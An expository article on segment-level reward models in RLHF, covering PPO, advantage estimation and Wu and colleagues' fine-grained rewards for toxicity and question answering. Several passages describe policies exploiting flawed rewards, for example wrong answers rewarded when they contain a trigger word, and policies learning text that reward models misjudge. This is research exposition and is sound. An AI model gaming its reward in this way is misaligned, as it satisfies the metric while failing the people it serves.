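# Segment-Level and Span-Level Reward Models in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

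## What is a segment-level reward, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A segment-level reward is a number that scores one part of a language model's response, such as a sentence, a clause or a phrase. Researchers use these rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train a language model to produce text people prefer. RLHF usually assigns one score to each complete response. A response may contain a correct answer, an invented date and a needless repetition, and a single score does not show which of them raised or lowered it. Segment-level methods score the parts separately, so training can encourage one clause and discourage another.

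### RLHF with one score per response

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, producing the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and used them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Third, the SFT model generated responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy.

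Rankings contain no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that connects its scores with people's choices. RLHF usually takes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$, it makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

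Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability over the choices people actually made:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. The labels are also noisy, since their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information about two texts that may each be hundreds of words long.

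The reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that maximizes its output without restraint can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

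Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT model, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the SFT model. Language models generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per token, so the penalty applies at every token, while the reward is given only once per response.

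Giving a whole response a single reward is crude but works rather well, and any case for finer rewards has to take that into account. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. With a single reward $R$ for the whole response, and ignoring the KL penalty, the reward $r_t$ is zero at every token except the last, where it equals $R$. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit environment, a term that comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The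 policy gives one response and receives one reward, and the episode ends.

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes of the policy is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. For each token it compares the current policy with the policy that generated the text, through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and it maximizes the average of

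$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, which limits the size of each update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

The quantity $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. A positive value makes the token more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely, so the advantage is where a token receives its credit or blame. The true advantage is the expected total reward after choosing this token, minus the expected total reward from the same point under the policy's average behavior. Neither expectation is available exactly. PPO therefore trains a value model $V$, a network that predicts from an unfinished response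 how much reward is still to come. Generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combines these predictions with the actual rewards:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The term $\delta_t$ measures how much the expected reward changes when token $t$ is added: the reward received, plus the new prediction, minus the old one. The advantage is the sum of this change and all later ones, with later changes weighted less. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is just $\delta_t$, which keeps noise low but lets errors in the value model bias the policy's updates. At $\lambda = 1$ and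 $\gamma = 1$ it is the total reward from token $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$, which removes this bias but adds noise from the randomness of every later token.

### Why a single final score is a weak signal

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLHF practitioners commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.95. A reward at the last token then reaches a token $n$ places earlier with a direct weight of $0.95^n$. This weight is about 0.13 for a token 40 places from the end and about 0.0000002 for one 300 places from the end, an ordinary distance in a long answer.

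Collecting the terms of the formula shows what fills the gap. Without the KL penalty, the advantage of a token $n$ places before the end is

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^n R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t)$$

The weights on $R$ and on the value model's later predictions add up to 1. Forty tokens from the end, $R$ gets 13% of the weight and the predictions get 87%. Three hundred tokens from the end, the predictions get nearly all of it. An early token can therefore receive the right credit only if the value model has learned, for example, that an invented date in the second sentence lowers the score a page later, and it has to learn this from one number per response.

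Yuan and colleagues documented a case in which the value model failed while they were training a model to solve competition mathematics with very long chains of reasoning. They initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model, a common practice that InstructGPT also used. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The value predictions therefore rose as the text became more complete, which made the advantages too high, especially for the earliest tokens. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell. They then pretrained the value model on responses from a fixed policy and used $\lambda = 1$ for its targets, while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. The score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0. Chat answers are much shorter, so a gain of that size is unlikely there, but the reward signal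 decays in the same way in any response when $\lambda < 1$.

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 everywhere would carry the final reward to every token at full strength, good and bad alike. Schulman and colleagues noted in 2015 that this mixes up the effect of one action with the effects of all the others, and that the noise grows with the length of the episode. Averaging out this noise requires many responses in which the good and bad parts occur in different combinations.

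Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes all the way in this direction. It has no value model. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for deciding which actions earned a reward, writes it as

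$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

with the same value for every token of the response. (Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation.) Zhang judges this crude but workable for reasoning responses of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known reasoning models, came out of GRPO training. So a sparse reward does not prevent learning. What it costs is precision, and with it a larger number of samples.

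The settings that worked best in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) give slight support to the decay argument. The paper compared whole-response rewards with denser ones on two tasks, reducing toxic text and answering questions at length, and tried $\lambda$ at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. On both tasks, 0.99 worked best for the whole-response reward and 0.95 for the denser rewards. At 0.99, a reward 40 tokens away keeps a direct weight of 0.67. Other settings varied in the same search, so this only hints that a distant reward needs a higher $\lambda$.

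Recent papers still discuss this problem. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) treats the sparse terminal reward as a significant challenge for RLHF, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes the whole-response score as coarse supervision that leaves the credit for individual parts underspecified.

### Between the whole response and the single token

Rewards can attach to a whole response, a segment or a token. Whole responses suit preference collection because people can compare two answers without explaining their choice. In training, however, a single score for the whole response means that one bad clause lowers the score of the good ones. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a model answering whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. Its first sentence wrongly claims that water takes longer to boil there, and its second correctly states that water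 boils at a lower temperature. In their example, a preference-based reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, and an update on that score makes both sentences less likely unless the value model distinguishes between them. Scoring each sentence for factuality, with −0.5 for the false one and +0.5 for the true one, separates them directly.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, argue against assigning rewards to individual tokens. Tokenizers cut words into fragments, and the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 includes "cod", "neo" and "redd". Such a fragment has little meaning alone. "Cod" may turn into "code" or "codfish", and whether it was a good choice depends on what comes next. Most reward models process text from left to right, so a score at that position cannot take the rest of the word into account. A token-level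 reward model therefore has to score fragments without enough information to judge them, and the policy then trains on those scores.

A segment is a run of consecutive tokens that receives one reward. Yin and colleagues want each segment to be semantically complete, long enough to judge and short enough that feedback comes often. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a reward ten tokens away keeps a direct weight of 0.60. Wu and colleagues divide text at sentence boundaries, commas and semicolons, while Yin and colleagues divide it where the SFT model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

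Adding more frequent rewards can change which policy is best, a risk that the sparse reward avoids. Schulman and colleagues (2015) discuss a known exception in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards along the way. The best policy stays the same if each extra reward has the form $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is some function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Segment scores from a learned model need not have that form. A policy that maximizes their sum may therefore produce responses other than the ones people would choose, and training also optimizes for any systematic error in the scores.

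### Two sources of segment scores

Some methods derive segment scores from marked errors. People or evaluator models read a response and mark the stretches that contain a mistake, usually with a category such as "irrelevant" or "factually wrong". Wu and colleagues' Fine-grained RLHF framework trains reward models on such marks. The marks give direct evidence of where the mistakes are, but somebody has to define the categories for each task and do the marking.

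Other methods infer segment scores from ordinary preferences between whole responses. Yin and colleagues train a model that scores every segment, combine the scores into one score per response, and fit that combined score to the preference labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. This method can use existing preference data, but each label constrains only the combined score, which many different divisions among the segments could produce. The model can learn a sensible division only because similar phrases recur across many comparisons. *S2T-RLHF* also starts from whole-response preferences, but it leaves the reward model unchanged and splits its final score first among sentences and then among tokens.

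Both sources differ from the process reward models used in mathematical reasoning, which score solution steps that can be checked. Annotators can judge whether a step is sound, or continuations can be sampled from it to see whether they reach the right answer. There is usually no such test for a clause in a chat response.

### A 12-token example

An invented case makes the later calculations easier to follow. Suppose that a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and that the policy answers: "Happy to help. George Eliot wrote that novel, published in eight parts." Counting each word as one token and ignoring punctuation, the answer has 12 tokens in three segments. A segment-level reward model gives them these raw scores:

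| Segment | Role | Tokens | Raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy to help | greeting | 3 (positions 1–3) | −0.1 |
| George Eliot wrote that novel | key fact | 5 (positions 4–8) | 0.8 |
| published in eight parts | closing detail | 4 (positions 9–12) | 0.4 |

Suppose also that each reward is placed on the last token of its segment, at positions 3, 8 and 12, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. A token receives credit only from rewards at its own position or later. The token "published" at position 9 is therefore affected by the 0.4 at position 12, which directly contributes $0.4 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.34$, but not by the rewards for the greeting and the key fact. A single score at position 12 would have combined all three parts.

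The separation is less clean for "Happy", at position 1. Its direct contribution is $-0.1 \times 0.95^2 + 0.8 \times 0.95^7 + 0.4 \times 0.95^{11} \approx 0.70$. This is clearly positive even though "Happy" begins the lowest-scoring segment, because the sum includes the discounted rewards of later segments. Segment rewards make the value model's task easier, but it still has to subtract the reward the policy would have received after any opening.

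The greeting's score of −0.1 means only that it ranked below the other two segments, since Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Yin and colleagues observed that greeting-like openings tend to receive relatively low rewards, although a polite assistant may well need them.

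## How are marked errors turned into separate reward models?

During training, the policy writes new text that nobody has marked, so it needs reward models that predict where an annotator would mark an error. Wu and colleagues established this approach in 2023 for long-form question answering, training a separate reward model for each kind of error. Each model has its own density, giving a reward per clause, per sentence or per response.

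### The QA-Feedback dataset

Wu and colleagues built their dataset, QA-Feedback, from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions with human-written answers of about 65 words. One question is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, which is ambiguous because the office changed hands that year. The model has to answer each question from Wikipedia passages supplied with it. The dataset has 3,853 training, 500 development and 948 test examples. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model, on 1,000 of the training examples. This SFT model wrote one response to each of the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and crowdworkers marked the errors.

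Workers chose among five labels for a faulty span. Wu and colleagues later merged these into two categories, according to whether a worker needs the passages to detect the error:

- **Relevance errors** are irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text.
- **Factual errors** are statements that contradict the passages or that the passages do not support.

Incompleteness is a third error category and applies only to the response as a whole. Workers identified the passage sentences whose content was missing from the response and noted whether each contained an answer, major background or minor background. Finally, they corrected the response with as few edits as possible.

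Workers could not mark overlapping spans, and they could give each span only one label. If a span had several faults, they chose the label by a fixed order that put irrelevance first, so a clause that was both irrelevant and false counted only as irrelevant. Workers therefore did not have to check facts in irrelevant text, but the dataset undercounts false statements. Relevance errors make up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%, and workers judged 75% of the responses incomplete.

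Workers took about six minutes to mark and correct one response. The same workers took about as long to compare four responses to the same question, which gives six pairs. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. The marking and comparison tasks each paid roughly $1.65 per example, so the marks on all 2,853 training responses cost about $4,700. Those marks gave labels for about 15,400 clauses and 5,000 sentences, while the preference task gave 14,981 usable comparisons.

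The labels are probably cleaner than most feedback would be. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 submissions to a qualification test, admitted 15 workers and monitored their output throughout. Workers also saw ASQA's human-written answer and were told to count background information as necessary only if that answer contained it. Wu and colleagues argue that annotators would not need such an answer in practice, but without one, annotators would have to decide how much background a reader wants.

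### How annotator agreement set the density

Two workers independently marked the same 300 responses, and they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. For example, the SFT model's answer to the Canadian question stated that Arthur Meighen was prime minister from 1920 to 1926, although the passages give two short terms more than four years apart. One careful reader might mark only the dates, and another might mark the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues told workers to mark the shortest possible span, but marked the whole sentence in their own illustration.

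Both readers would agree that the sentence contains an error, and workers usually agreed across the dataset as a whole. They agreed on whether a clause contained a relevance error for 83% of clauses, whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences, and whether a response was complete for 85% of responses. These percentages don't correct for chance. Two people labelling at random, but with the right overall frequencies, would agree on about half of the clauses and about 63% of the responses, so agreement is good but less impressive than the raw percentages make it look.

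Wu and colleagues therefore gave up the exact spans and scored each error type at the level of detail where annotators agreed. They scored relevance for each sub-sentence (their term for a part of a sentence separated by commas or semicolons), factuality for each sentence, and completeness for each response. A policy trained on these scores learns which segment contained the marked words, but not which words they were.

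Annotators disagree about boundaries in other tasks too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared marks on translation errors and found that no pair of annotators, human or machine, had an F1 score above 0.36 in any error category, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that language models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators on three tasks, including translation, but made errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers and cost far less per annotation. A new project could use language models to collect labels like those in QA-Feedback at lower cost, but it would still have to choose a density that tolerates disagreement about boundaries.

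### The relevance and factuality models

All three reward models start from Longformer, a text encoder designed for long inputs. The relevance model takes the question and then the response as input, with a separator token before each sub-sentence. A small classification layer uses the encoder's output at each separator to predict whether the sub-sentence after it contains an error. The encoder processes the whole input at once, so this prediction can use the words on both sides of the separator. Left-to-right reward models cannot do this, which was Yin and colleagues' objection to scoring single tokens. But the policy has to finish its response before the model can score any part of it.

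A sub-sentence gets the training label "has error" if any part of a marked relevance span falls inside it, and "no error" otherwise. A span that crosses a comma therefore gives two sub-sentences the error label. Wu and colleagues discarded relevance spans shorter than five words because most carried little information or came from overly strict workers. This left 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without.

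The factuality model works the same way on whole sentences, except that its input also includes the passages. Because labels could not overlap, workers did not check irrelevant text for factual errors, so a sentence with only a relevance mark may also be false. Labelling it "no error" could teach the model that a false statement is true. Wu and colleagues therefore masked the loss on these sentences, so they stay in the input but the model's predictions for them do not affect its training. That left 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 without any error. The mask is not used during reinforcement learning, so the factuality model scores every sentence, including irrelevant ones, for which it had few labels.

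Both models output +1 for "no error" and −1 for "has error". This discards their confidence, so a sentence with a 51% predicted probability of having no error gets the same reward as one with a 99% probability.

### The completeness model

Wu and colleagues used pairwise comparisons for the completeness reward model, citing earlier work in which people compared whole responses more reliably than they classified errors within them. They computed these comparisons from the corrected responses rather than asking people to make them.

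They matched each sub-sentence of a corrected response to the passage sentence with the most similar wording, which gave a set $S$ of passage sentences that a complete answer should draw on. The SFT model then wrote four new responses to the question, and the same matching gave a set $S'$ for each. The completeness score is the share of the required sentences that the response covers:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{|S' \cap S|}{|S|}$$

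If the corrected response draws on four passage sentences, a response that covers three of them scores 0.75 and one that covers a single sentence scores 0.25. The two form a training pair, with the first as the winner. Wu and colleagues dropped ties and trained the model on the remaining 6,821 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They checked 50 of the matches by hand and found that more than 90% were correct.

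The completeness model scores only coverage, so a response that copied out every passage would score 1. The relevance model is needed to offset this.

### Combining the rewards

For reward model $k$, let $T_j^k$ be the position of the last token in segment $j$. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

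The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]$ equals 1 when token $t$ ends segment $j$ and 0 otherwise, so each score is assigned to the last token of its segment. The weight $w_k$ scales the reward from model $k$, and the last term is the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and searched for values of the other two weights that let all three rewards rise during training. They chose 0.3 for both relevance and completeness, with $\beta = 0.3$.

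The answer about boiling water shows how the sum works. Both of its sentences are relevant, but the first, which begins "It takes longer", is false. If each word counts as one token, the sentences end at positions 10 and 23. Neither contains a comma, so each is a single sub-sentence. Suppose the completeness model gives the response +1.

| Position | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
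| 10 | 0.3 × (+1) | 0.5 × (−1) | none | −0.2 |
| 23 | 0.3 × (+1) | 0.5 × (+1) | 0.3 × (+1) | +1.1 |

All other positions receive only the KL penalty. If the policy gives the word "longer" at position 3 a probability of 0.4, and the SFT model gave it 0.2, the reward there is $-0.3 \times \log 2 \approx -0.21$.

A different factuality verdict on the first sentence would raise the reward at position 10 by 1.0, from −0.2 to +0.8. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, this difference enters the advantage estimate for the word "longer" with a direct weight of $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$. If the reward for the same verdict were given only at the end of the response, the weight would be $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

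How much each kind of error matters depends on how often each model gives a reward, as well as on the weights. A true but irrelevant sentence without commas receives $-0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2$ before the KL penalty, so adding it raises the total. If commas split the same sentence into three clauses, it receives $-0.9 + 0.5 = -0.4$, so adding it lowers the total.

The completeness score has to be rescaled, or it would be much larger than the other rewards. The relevance and factuality models output either +1 or −1, but a model trained on comparisons can output numbers of any size. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) followed Wu and colleagues' recommended settings. They subtracted a mean of −0.4468 from the raw completeness score, divided by a standard deviation of 8.3012 and then multiplied by 0.3. The +1 in the example therefore corresponds to a response one standard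 deviation above average, with a raw score of about 7.9.

### Accuracy and typical mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested the reward models on the development set. For the whole-response baseline, they trained an overall preference model on the workers' comparisons.

| Reward model | Scores each | Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | sub-sentence | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without | 69.6% |
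| Factuality | sentence | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without | 77.8% |
| Completeness | response | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% of pairs |
| Overall preference | response | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% of pairs |

The factuality model looks best partly because its baseline is higher. If the development set resembles the training labels, always predicting "no error" would be right about 68% of the time on sentences, which the factuality model judges, and 52% of the time on sub-sentences, which the relevance model judges. The factuality model would then beat its baseline by about 10 points and the relevance model by about 17. Chen and colleagues' training runs also suggest a high baseline for factuality, since their factuality models had 64% accuracy after two training steps.

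Wu and colleagues also examined 20 mistakes by each of these two models. All 20 of the relevance model's mistakes concerned background information that was neither clearly needed nor clearly out of place. The model rarely marked a direct answer to the question as irrelevant. The annotation rules probably explain part of this, because whether background counted as relevant depended on ASQA's human-written answer. The model isn't given that answer, so it has to predict what another writer chose to include.

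The factuality model often failed on sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages. It did better on the most damaging errors, which were in direct answers where the SFT model had invented something or picked a random name from a passage. These made up more than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked, and the factuality model caught over 80% of them.

Wu and colleagues argue that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than one specific fault, citing the completeness model's 70.9% accuracy against the preference model's 57.2%. That is plausible, but the two models were solving different tasks. The completeness labels come from a formula that counts matching sentences, so human disagreement doesn't make them harder to learn. The preference labels record the choices people made after weighing every kind of error at once. A fair test would have the same people compare the same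 pairs, once for completeness and once for overall quality. The whole-response baseline also learned from a reward model only seven points better than chance, which affects how to read the training results.

### What these error rates mean for training

The relevance model misses about 31% of faulty sub-sentences and wrongly penalizes about 30% of acceptable ones. For the factuality model, the figures are about 28% and 20%. These are rough estimates based on the reported accuracies and F1 scores and the label frequencies in the training data.

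Theory suggests that a policy can learn from rewards this noisy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed training with a checker that sometimes rewards bad responses and sometimes rejects good ones. The outcome depends on

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

where a false positive is a reward for something bad. The policy improves when $J$ is above zero, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Above zero, noise mainly slows learning down. The estimates above give a $J$ of about 0.4 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality. Rad and colleagues studied GRPO with a single right-or-wrong reward per response, so extending their result to segments and PPO is an inference.

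Experiments are less reassuring than the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect automatic rewards. In one, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed, which gives a $J$ of 0.4, about the same as for the relevance model. Tolerance of noise evidently depends on the policy as well as the error rate.

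These results all concern random errors. The mistakes that Wu and colleagues found follow patterns, which is potentially worse because a policy can learn to write the kind of text that a reward model scores incorrectly, whereas it cannot learn to cause a random error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied this by adding trigger patterns to an otherwise correct checker of arithmetic answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this kind in which wrong answers earned a reward if they contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half of the time did not cause such damage, because it gave the policy too little advantage.

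Paraphrases are likely to trigger errors in the factuality model. If the model rejects accurate paraphrases, PPO will push the policy toward copying from the passages. If it accepts inaccurate ones, PPO will push the policy toward fluent invention. Gupta and Joshi report a related problem with process reward models. Rewording the responses of a policy trained against one such model erased 43% of its gain in reward. The KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit these errors, but it does not correct the reward.

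A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Chen and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes on QA-Feedback, using reward models taken from different stages of training. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. However, the reward models used to evaluate the policies have accuracies that match those of Wu and colleagues' models to the decimal, which means they were wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Chen and colleagues' settings also list a single random seed, so the best of many runs with intermediate reward models may be partly due to luck.

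Other work supports the general point. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the increase in reward during training depended strongly on how widely a reward model's scores varied across the policy's own responses, and that accuracy alone could be a poor guide. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically, for a simplified policy, that a wrong reward does little harm if the policy rarely produces the text that receives it. The SFT model in QA-Feedback mostly copied from the passages, so the factuality model's trouble with paraphrases may have mattered little at first. A policy that paraphrases freely, as current chat models do, would run into this problem far more often.

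The weaknesses also affect later research that reuses the data and code Wu and colleagues released in mid-2023. *Bone Soups* (2025), which merges models trained for different objectives, uses the same three reward models.

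## What did training on several fine-grained rewards achieve?

Wu and colleagues tested fine-grained rewards on two tasks. The first, making GPT-2 produce less toxic text, involves only one kind of error, so it isolates the effect of giving rewards more often. The second, question answering with the relevance, factuality and completeness models, changes both the kind of feedback and its frequency. Fine-grained rewards were clearly better on the toxicity task. They also reduced specific errors in question answering, but the gain in overall quality was small and uncertain.

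### Reducing toxic text

The first experiment compared two policies, both GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million parameters. They continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 web sentences that tend to draw offensive text from GPT-2, in at most 48 tokens. The reward came from Perspective, a toxicity detector that scores text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity of the text so far.

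| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| RLHF, whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| RLHF, sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four continuations of a prompt, averaged over the test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the larger GPT-2 XL, and a low value suggests fluent text. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that steer word choice during generation without changing the policy.

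Sentence rewards cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the whole-response reward, and barely affected fluency. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, though each sentence required an extra call to Perspective. Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score, so some of the measured improvement may come from toxic text that it fails to recognize. This problem applies equally to both rewards, so it is a weaker objection to the comparison between them.

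### Why the toxicity comparison is unusually clean

Let $\tau_j$ be the toxicity score of the first $j$ sentences taken together, and $\tau_0$ the score before the first sentence. Sentence $j$ earns $\tau_{j-1} - \tau_j$. When these rewards are added up, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\tau_{j-1} - \tau_j) = \tau_0 - \tau_n = (1 - \tau_n) + (\tau_0 - 1)$$

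The term $1 - \tau_n$ is the whole-response reward, and $\tau_0 - 1$ is the same for every continuation of a prompt. So with a discount $\gamma$ of 1, the two rewards rank all continuations identically and differ only in timing. This is a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, with $\Phi = -\tau$.

Suppose the toxicity score starts at 0.05 and is 0.08, 0.40 and 0.35 after each of three sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.03, −0.32 and +0.05, which add up to −0.30. The whole-response reward is 0.65, which is that sum plus the constant 0.95. With sentence rewards, nearly all the penalty falls on the second sentence. The third gets a small positive reward because it dilutes the second, although the text as a whole is still fairly toxic.

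The value model matters too. A perfect one would predict the following amounts of reward still to come, leaving out the KL penalty:

$$V_{\text{whole}}(s_t) = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\tau_n \mid s_t], \qquad V_{\text{sentence}}(s_t) = \tau_{\text{so far}} - \mathbb{E}[\tau_n \mid s_t]$$

Here $\tau_{\text{so far}}$ is the score at the end of the last complete sentence. Putting either prediction into the formula for $\delta_t$ gives the same result, $\mathbb{E}[\tau_n \mid s_t] - \mathbb{E}[\tau_n \mid s_{t+1}]$, which is the drop in expected final toxicity when the policy adds token $t$. So with a perfect value model, every token would get the same advantage under both rewards, for any $\lambda$.

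So sentence rewards help only because real value models are imperfect. With sentence rewards, even a value model that always outputs zero is useful, because predicting zero amounts to assuming that the final toxicity will equal the toxicity so far. With the whole-response reward, the value model has to learn to recognize toxic text before it is useful. Wu and colleagues used the small GPT-2 base as the value model to save memory, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. The distance between early tokens and the final reward explains less of the gap, because the whole-response run used $\lambda = 0.99$, which gave the final reward a direct weight of 0.62 even at the first of 48 tokens.

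The two runs also used different KL coefficients, 0.3 for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for the sentence reward. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both and chose settings that gave similar perplexity. They found that a higher coefficient raises toxicity and lowers perplexity, so the weaker penalty probably accounts for part of the sentence policy's lower toxicity. But it cannot explain why that policy was also more fluent. The paper does not report $\gamma$, and if it is below 1, the two rewards are only approximately equivalent.

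### Results in question answering

The question-answering policy was T5-large, with about 770 million parameters. Wu and colleagues compared four systems:

- the SFT model;
- preference RLHF, which starts from the SFT model and uses one whole-response reward;
- fine-grained RLHF, which starts from the SFT model and uses the three reward models;
- SFT-Full, which they fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions.

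The workers who had marked the training data then marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. Fine-grained RLHF made fewer factual errors than any of the other systems. Preference RLHF also made far fewer than the SFT model. Fine-grained RLHF did little to reduce irrelevant or repetitive text, and preference RLHF produced more of it than the SFT model.

For example, on a question about Canada's prime minister in 1920, both RLHF policies corrected the SFT model's mistake about Arthur Meighen's dates, but the preference-trained policy also listed the years he led the Conservative Party, which the question didn't cover.

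Workers compared answers in pairs and judged the fine-grained RLHF answer more complete than the preference-RLHF answer in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with 71% ties. A fair coin would produce a split this uneven (39 to 19) only about 1% of the time. On overall quality, they rated the fine-grained answer better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with 45% ties. A coin would produce a split like that (61 to 49) almost 30% of the time, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the fine-grained answers overall. Preference RLHF trained directly on judgments of overall quality, so roughly matching it there is a respectable result, although its reward model was only slightly better than chance, which makes it a weak baseline.

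Fine-grained RLHF won 22% of the completeness comparisons against SFT-Full and lost 17%, a gap that could also be due to chance. But it needed much less human work. Based on the annotation times in Wu and colleagues' paper, its data take about 535 hours to produce, including the time to write the 1,000 answers used to train the SFT model, compared with about 960 hours for SFT-Full.

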